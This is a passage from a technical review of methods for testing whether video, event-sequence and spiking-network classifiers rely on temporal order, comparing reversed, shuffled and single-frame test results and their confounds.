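With both corrections, C3D came within 6 points of its normal accuracy on UCF101 and within 5 on Kinetics, without any real motion. The generator alone recovered 16 of the 25 points lost on UCF101, so most of that drop came from distribution shift. For about 40% of UCF101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes, accuracy was within a point of normal. These included walking a dog, where the dog alone identifies the action. Push-ups in UCF101 and juggling in Kinetics depended most on real movement.

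The corrected gaps may be slightly too small. For each generated clip, the test used C3D's most confident answer from several attempts, but C3D had only one attempt at the original clip. Extra attempts might have raised accuracy on the originals too.

The same reasoning applies to reversal. A network that does worse on reversed clips may be responding to misleading information, or the input may just be unfamiliar, and the size of the drop can't show which.

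The results for repeated frames don't apply to reversed clips, because repeating a frame removes all movement, whereas reversal keeps every frame and the amount of movement between neighbouring frames. The five networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested lost at most 0.4 points on reversed Kinetics clips, while C3D lost 16 points on repeated frames. But the small losses on Kinetics don't prove that unfamiliarity is harmless elsewhere, because a network that has learned to ignore the direction of time won't be affected by reversed clips, while one trained on Something-Something might be.

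How unfamiliar a reversed clip looks also depends on the action. *DisMo* (2025) plotted its video encoder's features for forward and reversed clips on a two-dimensional map. The two groups separated for diving into a pool but not for push-ups, so unfamiliarity probably matters most for actions that can't happen in reverse.

V-JEPA's features didn't separate for either kind of action, which the paper takes as evidence that they mostly encode appearance. That conclusion is doubtful, because a map of this kind can miss information that the features contain. Other researchers trained simple classifiers that detected playback direction from V-JEPA's features with more than 80% accuracy.

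Measuring accuracy on reversed clips of classes that keep their label, such as clapping, can estimate how much unfamiliarity lowers accuracy. These classes have no opposite action, so a fall in accuracy can't come from the network correctly recognizing one. The estimate is probably too low for other classes, because reversed clapping looks natural, unlike a candle that grows as it burns.

Comparing networks trained on different classes can also help explain a drop in accuracy. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues trained one architecture on the 50 classes that people found hardest to recognise with shuffled frames, and again on 50 that people found easy. Shuffling the test frames lowered the first network's accuracy much more. Shuffled frames should differ from both networks' training videos by about the same amount, so unfamiliar input alone can't explain the difference.

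### Retraining on reordered data

A drop in accuracy at test time is evidence only about the trained network being tested. Finding out whether the task itself needs temporal order requires training a network on reordered data.

Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues (2024) did both in *EBES*, a benchmark for classifying event sequences. An event here is a timestamped record, such as a bank transaction or a hospital measurement, not the output of an event camera.

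They first shuffled only the test sequences. They left the last event in place because some of their networks base the answer on the state after that event, so a shortcut based on the last event would still have worked after the shuffling. Then they removed the timestamps and trained a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, from scratch on sequences in their original order and on shuffled ones.

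The table gives the GRU's accuracy in percent, calculated from the reported relative changes. ArabicDigits contains spoken digits, ElectricDevices contains measurements from different kinds of electrical device, and Pendulum is an artificial dataset designed to require timing.

| Dataset | Normal | Only test data shuffled | Retrained without timestamps, original order | Retrained without timestamps, shuffled |
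|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 97.5 | 51.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 |
| ElectricDevices | 74.1 | 22.6 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| Pendulum | 68.3 | 16.3 | 27.7 | 24.7 |

Shuffling the test digits cut the GRU's accuracy by nearly half, but a GRU trained on shuffled digits did almost as well as the original. The first network had learned to depend on an order that the task barely requires. On ElectricDevices, retraining recovered most but not all of the lost accuracy, so order does help there.

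Shuffling the Pendulum test data removed no information, because each event kept its timestamp and a network could in principle have worked out the original order. A Transformer without position codes scored 65.8% whether or not the test events were shuffled. The GRU fell to 16.3% on the shuffled events because it processes events in the order they arrive.

The accuracy a network loses on shuffled sequences can depend heavily on its architecture. On the Retail dataset, where the task is to predict a customer's age group from purchases, three networks scored between 53% and 55% on normal sequences. When Osin and colleagues shuffled the test sequences, the Transformer lost 0.1% of its accuracy, the GRU lost 2%, and ConvTran, a network designed for regular time series, lost 29%. The GRU lost no accuracy when it was retrained on shuffled sequences. ConvTran's large drop is therefore poor evidence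 that predicting a customer's age group requires order.

The retraining test needs some adjustment for reversal, because training a network on clips that all run backwards would show little about whether the task needs order. Reversal doesn't destroy any information, so even a network that relies completely on order could learn the reversed actions. Such training can still show that reversed clips aren't inherently harder to recognise, if the new network is as accurate on them as the original is on forward clips.

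Researchers could remove direction as a cue by reversing each training clip with a probability of one half and leaving its label unchanged. About half the clips labelled "opening" would then show a door closing, so the network could no longer learn to tell opening from closing. If accuracy on forward test clips stayed the same, the task wouldn't need direction.

### Artefacts of the reversed recording

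Mistakes in building a reversed test set can also lower accuracy. With event-camera data, reversing the timestamps without swapping the polarities makes a light object look dark. Researchers can check for this by testing all four combinations of original or reversed timestamps and original or swapped polarities. If swapping the polarities alone lowers accuracy, the network is sensitive to contrast, and part of any drop from reversing only the timestamps may be due to the change in contrast.

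Padding needs a similar check. If reversing a recording makes the spoken word start 300 milliseconds later, testing the network on the forward word with the same delay shows how much the delay alone lowers accuracy.

Video compression leaves traces that have a direction in time. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a video file stores a complete picture only occasionally. For the frames in between, it stores how parts of the previous frame move, plus a correction. Small errors can therefore carry over from frame to frame until the next complete picture, and this pattern runs backwards in a reversed clip.

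Compression traces matter most for networks trained to detect playback direction, like the one Wei and colleagues tested. They are of little use to an action classifier trained only on forward clips, because they run the same way in every class. But they could still make reversed clips look different from the clips it was trained on.

Saving the reversed clips as new video files compresses them again. Saving the forward clips again with the same settings removes this difference between the two test sets, but not the traces of the original compression. Shrinking the frames in both sets should weaken those traces.

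### Correct answers marked wrong

Accuracy can also drop because the test marks correct answers wrong. *STM* (2019), which presents a network for recognising actions, points out that reversing a clip of someone opening something turns the action into closing, but the usual test keeps the original label.

Rahman examined what determines the direction that a video-language model reports for a reversed clip. The model's prior knowledge of how events usually happen favours the original direction, and so do the position codes if each frame keeps its original code. The order of the pictures favours the reversed direction. When the codes and the pictures conflicted, one model named the reversed event 2.4 times as often as expected by chance, and was nearly as accurate as when they agreed. All of these correct responses would count as errors if they were scored against the original answers.

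Someone who treated accuracy on reversed clips as a measure of robustness could therefore choose the wrong model. Oyama and colleagues scored three variants of their model on CiA-Charades, using the original descriptions for both directions:

| Variant | Forward | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss for clips and their reversals | 67.3 | 42.7 |
| More weight on reversed and shuffled clips as wrong matches | 71.2 | 40.8 |
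| Extra loss based on how the opposite descriptions differ | 73.4 | 39.5 |

The variant that is best at telling opposite actions apart has the lowest score on reversed clips. The order is the same on CiA-EPIC.

Scoring the reversed clips against swapped labels corrects this. A high score also makes it unlikely that unfamiliar input caused the drop, because a network confused by strange clips shouldn't consistently choose the opposite action. But the last-frame classifier would also score 100% under swapped labels, so the half-clip test is still necessary.

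### Direction of movement and order of stages

Playing a clip backwards reverses both the direction of every movement and the order of the action's stages. A network may depend on only one of these. Cutting the clip into blocks lets researchers test them separately.

Take a clip of 12 frames and cut it into three blocks of four. One version reverses the frames within each block but keeps the blocks in order:

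4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, 12, 11, 10, 9.

The other keeps the frames within each block in order but reverses the order of the blocks:

9, 10, 11, 12, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4.

If the clip shows someone making an omelette, with one stage in each block, the first version shows the cracking, whisking and pouring in their usual order, but plays each stage backward. The second version shows the pouring, then the whisking, then the cracking, each played forward. A network that relies on the direction of movement should do worse on the first version, and one that relies on the order of stages should do worse on the second.

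Both versions contain jumps that the original clip doesn't have, such as the one from frame 1 to frame 8. The second version is the first played backwards, so its jumps connect the same pairs of frames. A difference in accuracy therefore can't come from one version having more or larger jumps.

The first version starts with an early frame and ends with a late one, as the original does, but the second version starts with a late frame and ends with an early one. A network that relies on the first and last frames could therefore do badly on the second version without using the order of the stages.

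As the block length increases from one frame to the whole clip, the first version changes from the original clip to the full reversal. The length at which accuracy starts to fall gives a rough idea of how long a stretch of movement the network uses.

No study of video classifiers seems to have compared the two versions. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* ran a test similar to the second, in which it moved whole segments of a clip, and its four encoders performed fairly well.

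*Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes earlier findings that people still understand speech well when short segments are reversed, but less well as the segments get longer. In the paper's own tests, speech recognition software made many errors when the segments were particularly short or particularly long. Reversing long segments can reverse whole sounds. Very short segments create many joins, and the paper notes that local reversal changes the sound's spectrum, so some of the errors on short segments may come from the editing itself.

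A model can detect the direction of small changes without learning which way a whole event runs. *DiRGeo* (2026), which studies direction in visual features, trained models on frames in original, reversed and random order. All three kinds of training gave better than 50% accuracy at telling local steps from their reversals, so the paper measures the direction of the whole event separately, using an asymmetry summed over the sequence.

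## When accuracy holds although the network uses time

Suppose a lamp flashes at one of two speeds, and a network has to say which. Each clip has eight frames, with 1 for a lit frame and 0 for a dark one:

fast: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

slow: 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

Both clips have four lit frames and four dark ones, so a model that ignores frame order does no better than chance. A network that counts the changes between neighbouring frames finds seven in the fast clip and three in the slow one, and classifies both correctly. Reversing the clips doesn't change these counts, so the network's reversal drop is zero even though it relies entirely on temporal order. Shuffling the frames would reveal this reliance, because it makes the two classes indistinguishable and accuracy falls to 50%.

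### Cues that survive reversal

Yu and colleagues built two artificial tasks around timing cues of this kind before turning to spoken digits. In the first, ten input channels send spikes in pairs, and the class depends on the time gap within each pair and on the overall firing rate. A spiking network scored about 95%. When they moved the spikes to random times, accuracy fell to about 75%, which is the most a network can score from the firing rate alone.

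A pair of spikes 20 milliseconds apart in these recordings is still 20 milliseconds apart after reversal, and the pairs occur at random positions. The reversed test set would therefore be statistically the same as a new forward one, and no network should lose accuracy on it, however it works.

The second task has 60 channels in three groups, and the class depends on which two groups are active together. Each group switches between active and quiet at random, and the total number of spikes is balanced, so counting spikes doesn't reveal the class. A spiking network solved this task almost perfectly. Reversal leaves the same channels active together, as it does in the digits with equalised spike counts.

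Some video labels have the same property. In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated training clips for video-language models with labels that a model can't learn without frame order. They require the unordered collection of frames to have the same distribution under two competing labels, so a model that ignores order can do no better than always choosing the more common label.

Many labels have an opposite, such as speeding up and slowing down, and reversal swaps the two, but other labels have no opposite. In one task, an object moves back and forth between 1 and 12 times in a clip of about 30 seconds, and the model has to count the cycles. The object covers the same stretch at a constant speed whatever the count, so its positions are spread almost evenly and the unordered frames reveal almost nothing about the number. Reversing the clip doesn't change the number of cycles, so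 a model that had learned to count perfectly would show no reversal drop.

### Actions that look the same both ways

A jump takes a person up and then down. If the heights in five frames are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, the reversed clip has the same heights in the same order. Even a network that answers "jumping" only when it detects a rise followed by a fall will give the same answer for both clips.

Real clips are rarely so symmetrical, but many come close. Matta and colleagues took their clips from an experiment in *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow* (Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa, 2023). On 63 of the 360 clips, the ten viewers did no better than guessing which way the video ran. All ten thought a clip of cats eating ran forwards, whichever way it was played. Back-and-forth movement, as in eating, swinging or playing an instrument, made the direction harder to tell by about as much as a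 falling object made it easier.

A clip from an invariant class keeps its label when reversed, so a classifier can give the same correct answer in both directions whether or not it uses the movement. Price and Damen found that their network generally kept its correct answers when clips from these classes were reversed.

### Static cues that make up for lost order

A network may also use order but have enough other evidence to reach the same answer without it. Suppose a network adds up evidence for "opening" and gives that answer if the total is above zero. Static cues contribute 3, and the movement contributes 1 forwards and −1 backwards. The total falls from 4 to 2 when the video is reversed, so the answer stays the same. If the network converts totals into probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence falls from 98% to 88%, which would change the temporal divergence score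 but not the accuracy.

The Kinetics results from Nguyen and colleagues show how much a reversed test can miss. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Forward | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViC-S | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| TSM | 71.8 | 71.7 | 70.7 |
| TimeSformer | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| UniFormer | 80.8 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| Swin-B | 80.6 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

On the reversed test alone, none of the five networks seems to use order, but shuffling lowers the accuracy of UniFormer and Swin-B more than that of the other three. The unfamiliar jumps in shuffled clips may disrupt these two networks' predictions, or the networks may use the amount of movement, which shuffling changes but reversal preserves. In either case, a drop of 0.4 points on reversed clips doesn't show that they make no use of order. They don't depend on it much, though, since both still classify about 77% of shuffled clips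 correctly.

Removing static cues shows more directly what they conceal. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) tested whether video networks could identify basketball players from their free throws. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy only moderately on ordinary video, but much more on silhouettes, which hide the player's face, jersey and texture. The networks were also trained on shuffled frames, so unfamiliar input can't explain the drops in accuracy. The order of the movements was informative in both kinds of video, but with ordinary video the networks could identify players largely without it.

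The text-search results in *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* fit the same explanation. Shuffling lowered CLIP4Clip's score by 19 points when the descriptions used general templates, but by only 4 when they named the objects. The model may have been able to use order in the second case too, or it may have learned less about order because the objects helped so much.

### The 2021 shuffling study

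In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled Kinetics clips to counter adversarial attacks, which add tiny changes to a video to make a network misclassify it. They hoped that shuffling would disrupt the attack without greatly reducing the network's normal accuracy.

One experiment started with ten random test clips from each of the 400 classes and kept the 1,900 that four networks (I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D) all classified correctly. When every frame in a clip was replaced with copies of a single frame, the networks still classified between 62% and 69% of the clips correctly. Shuffling all the frames lowered accuracy less. A clip of a horse and rider at a breeding farm was classified correctly in all 100 random frame orders, whereas a clip of someone eating chips in front of a plain wooden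 wall was often misclassified.

The selection makes these figures hard to apply to Kinetics as a whole. It left out more than half of the clips, and those that four different networks all get right probably contain unusually clear static cues, which would make the networks seem less dependent on order than they are. But starting from 100% accuracy has the opposite effect, because every changed answer counts as a loss and no wrong answer can become right by chance.

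Hwang and colleagues also trained a network on artificial clips in which only the direction of movement revealed the class, with eight possible directions. With all the frames shuffled, it scored 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They suggest that some neighbouring frames in a shuffled clip happen to stay in a consistent order, and found that accuracy on the real clips was higher when more neighbouring frames stayed in order.

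A simpler possibility is that the model used the line along which the object moved, which unordered frames still show. If the eight directions form four opposite pairs, an order-blind model could find the line, guess between its two directions and score 50%. The 28.7% is well below that, so it isn't evidence that any information about order survived the shuffling.

### Networks trained to give the same answer both ways

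Some training methods are meant to produce a reversal drop of zero. Zuo, Ding and colleagues (2024) use reversed recordings to keep spiking networks from overfitting in *Temporal Reversal Regularization for Spiking Neural Networks*. They called the method temporal reversed training in an earlier version of the paper.

The network processes each training recording twice, once forwards and once with its time steps in reverse order. For each version, the method averages the outputs over time and turns them into class probabilities, *p* for the forward version and *q* for the reversed one. It then minimises

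loss = cross-entropy(forward output, label) + 4 × *D*(*p*‖*q*).

The first term rewards the right answer on the forward recording. The second is the KL divergence, the same quantity that Xue and colleagues use in their temporal divergence score, and it penalises any difference between the two sets of probabilities. (The probabilities are slightly softened first, which is where the factor of 4 comes from.)

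The full method adds another term, which trains the network to classify the product of its second-to-last layer's firing rates for the forward and reversed versions. Since the product is the same whichever version comes first, this term also rewards features that don't depend on direction.

With five time steps, reversal alone raised accuracy on DVS Gesture from 87.85% to 91.32%, and the full method raised it to 91.67%, which is 11 more of the 288 recordings classified correctly than at 87.85%. On CIFAR10-DVS, the full method raised accuracy from 73.97% to 77.60%.

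The gain on DVS Gesture is surprising because reversal should swap the clockwise and counterclockwise classes. But Zuo and colleagues reverse only the order of the time steps and don't swap the polarities, so the ON and OFF pattern within each step still shows the original direction. A network can use this pattern to satisfy both parts of the loss without relying on temporal order.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that reversal causes confusion for actions such as waving from left to right, but argue that the network can still learn the correct order from the forward output. It can learn this only to the extent that it fails to minimise the second term, because a network that gives the same output in both directions can't distinguish two actions that differ only in direction.

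Replacing reversal with random shuffling gave 91.09% accuracy on DVS Gesture, 0.6 points less than the full method. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of coherent temporal features. The small gap fits the earlier evidence that this dataset hardly requires temporal order.

A reversed test does not measure how much a network uses time if the network was trained to give the same answers in both directions. Matching answers show that the training worked, but the network might rely on rhythm, the amount of movement or single frames. Swapping the polarities in the test could still cause a large drop in accuracy on the rotation classes, because training never made the network insensitive to that change.

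### Averages that hide a few classes

Kinetics has 400 classes, so a network can fail completely on a few of them while its average accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. If every class has the same number of clips, two classes falling from 80% to zero would lower the average by that much.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues used human viewers to choose their 50 temporal classes so that the choice wouldn't depend on the weaknesses of a particular network. Viewers saw 15 to 30 clips per class, shuffled and in normal order. A class qualified if viewers recognised more than 70% of its normal clips and shuffling lowered their accuracy by more than 40 points in Kinetics or 60 in Something-Something. Classes that viewers often confused with a qualifying one could also be included. Ski jumping had the largest drop, 73 points, because viewers mistook it for other kinds of skiing.

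For comparison, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues picked 50 static classes, including clapping, from those that people recognised about as well with shuffled frames as with ordered ones. The split is imperfect. Lifting one end of something and letting it drop is on both lists, and the static list includes turning the camera upwards, although people can't tell from shuffled frames whether a camera turned up or down.

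They then gave each network a temporal score, its accuracy on the temporal classes minus its accuracy on the static ones. The table shows the scores in points and overall accuracy in percent, for ordinary video and for optical flow.

| Network | Video: accuracy | Video: temporal score | Flow: accuracy | Flow: temporal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 51.5 | 3.6 | 43.4 | 6.3 |
| R3D | 50.5 | 5.2 | 45.5 | 7.4 |
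| R(2+1)D | 44.6 | 4.2 | 41.9 | 9.5 |
| R2D | 31.8 | 1.1 | 22.2 | 8.7 |

On ordinary video, I3D has the highest accuracy but only the third-highest temporal score. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues suspect this is because its filters began as copies of an image network's filters. I3D also differs from the other networks in layout, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

The temporal score is the difference between a network's accuracy on temporal classes and its accuracy on static classes, so a network can score high without recognising temporal classes well. R2D with optical flow has the second-highest score in the table and the lowest accuracy. On ordinary video, R2D processes each frame separately and can't use order, yet it does slightly better on temporal classes than on static ones. Its score of 1.1 is therefore a better baseline than zero.

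A reversed test restricted to the temporal classes could still miss a network's use of time, because some of these classes, such as tap dancing, playing drums and bouncing on a trampoline, look much the same backwards. Others, such as covering and uncovering something, turn into each other when reversed. Shuffling the frames can identify classes that need temporal information of any kind, but only some of those classes need the direction of time.

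### Reading the three tests together

Comparing reversed, shuffled and single-frame results rules out many of these mistakes, but not all. Luan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on clips they had generated, then tested it on TOMATO, a set of questions about motion. It scored 54.6% on forward clips, 25.6% on shuffled ones and 24.5% on reversed ones. The model had often followed the reversed movement correctly, although from these scores alone reversal seems only to have destroyed information, as shuffling does. On the 457 questions whose answer has an opposite, it chose that opposite for 54.5% of the reversed clips, compared with 19.9% before training.

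The table gives the most defensible interpretation of each pattern of results. Results are relative to accuracy on forward clips. The table applies only to networks that can detect frame order and weren't trained to ignore it.

| Reversed | Shuffled | Single frame | Most defensible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Static appearance is enough for these clips. The network may still use order where static cues are weaker. |
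| Same | Same | Lower | Several frames help, but their order doesn't matter. A repeated frame may also be unfamiliar input. |
| Same | Lower | Lower | The network responds to order but not to direction. It may use rhythm or the amount of movement, or the jumps in shuffled clips may confuse it. |
| Lower | Nearly the same | Any | Static cues are enough when order is missing, but reversed movement misleads the network. An error in the reversed test set is also possible. |
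| Lowest | Lower | Lower | The network uses direction, and reversed clips lead it to wrong answers. It may follow the movement or only recognise the first or last frame. |
| Lower | About as low as reversed | Lower | Order matters, but only swapped labels can show whether the network recognised the opposite action. |
| Lower | Lowest | Lower | Order matters, and shuffled clips are probably unfamiliar as well, so the size of the shuffling drop overstates the use of order. |
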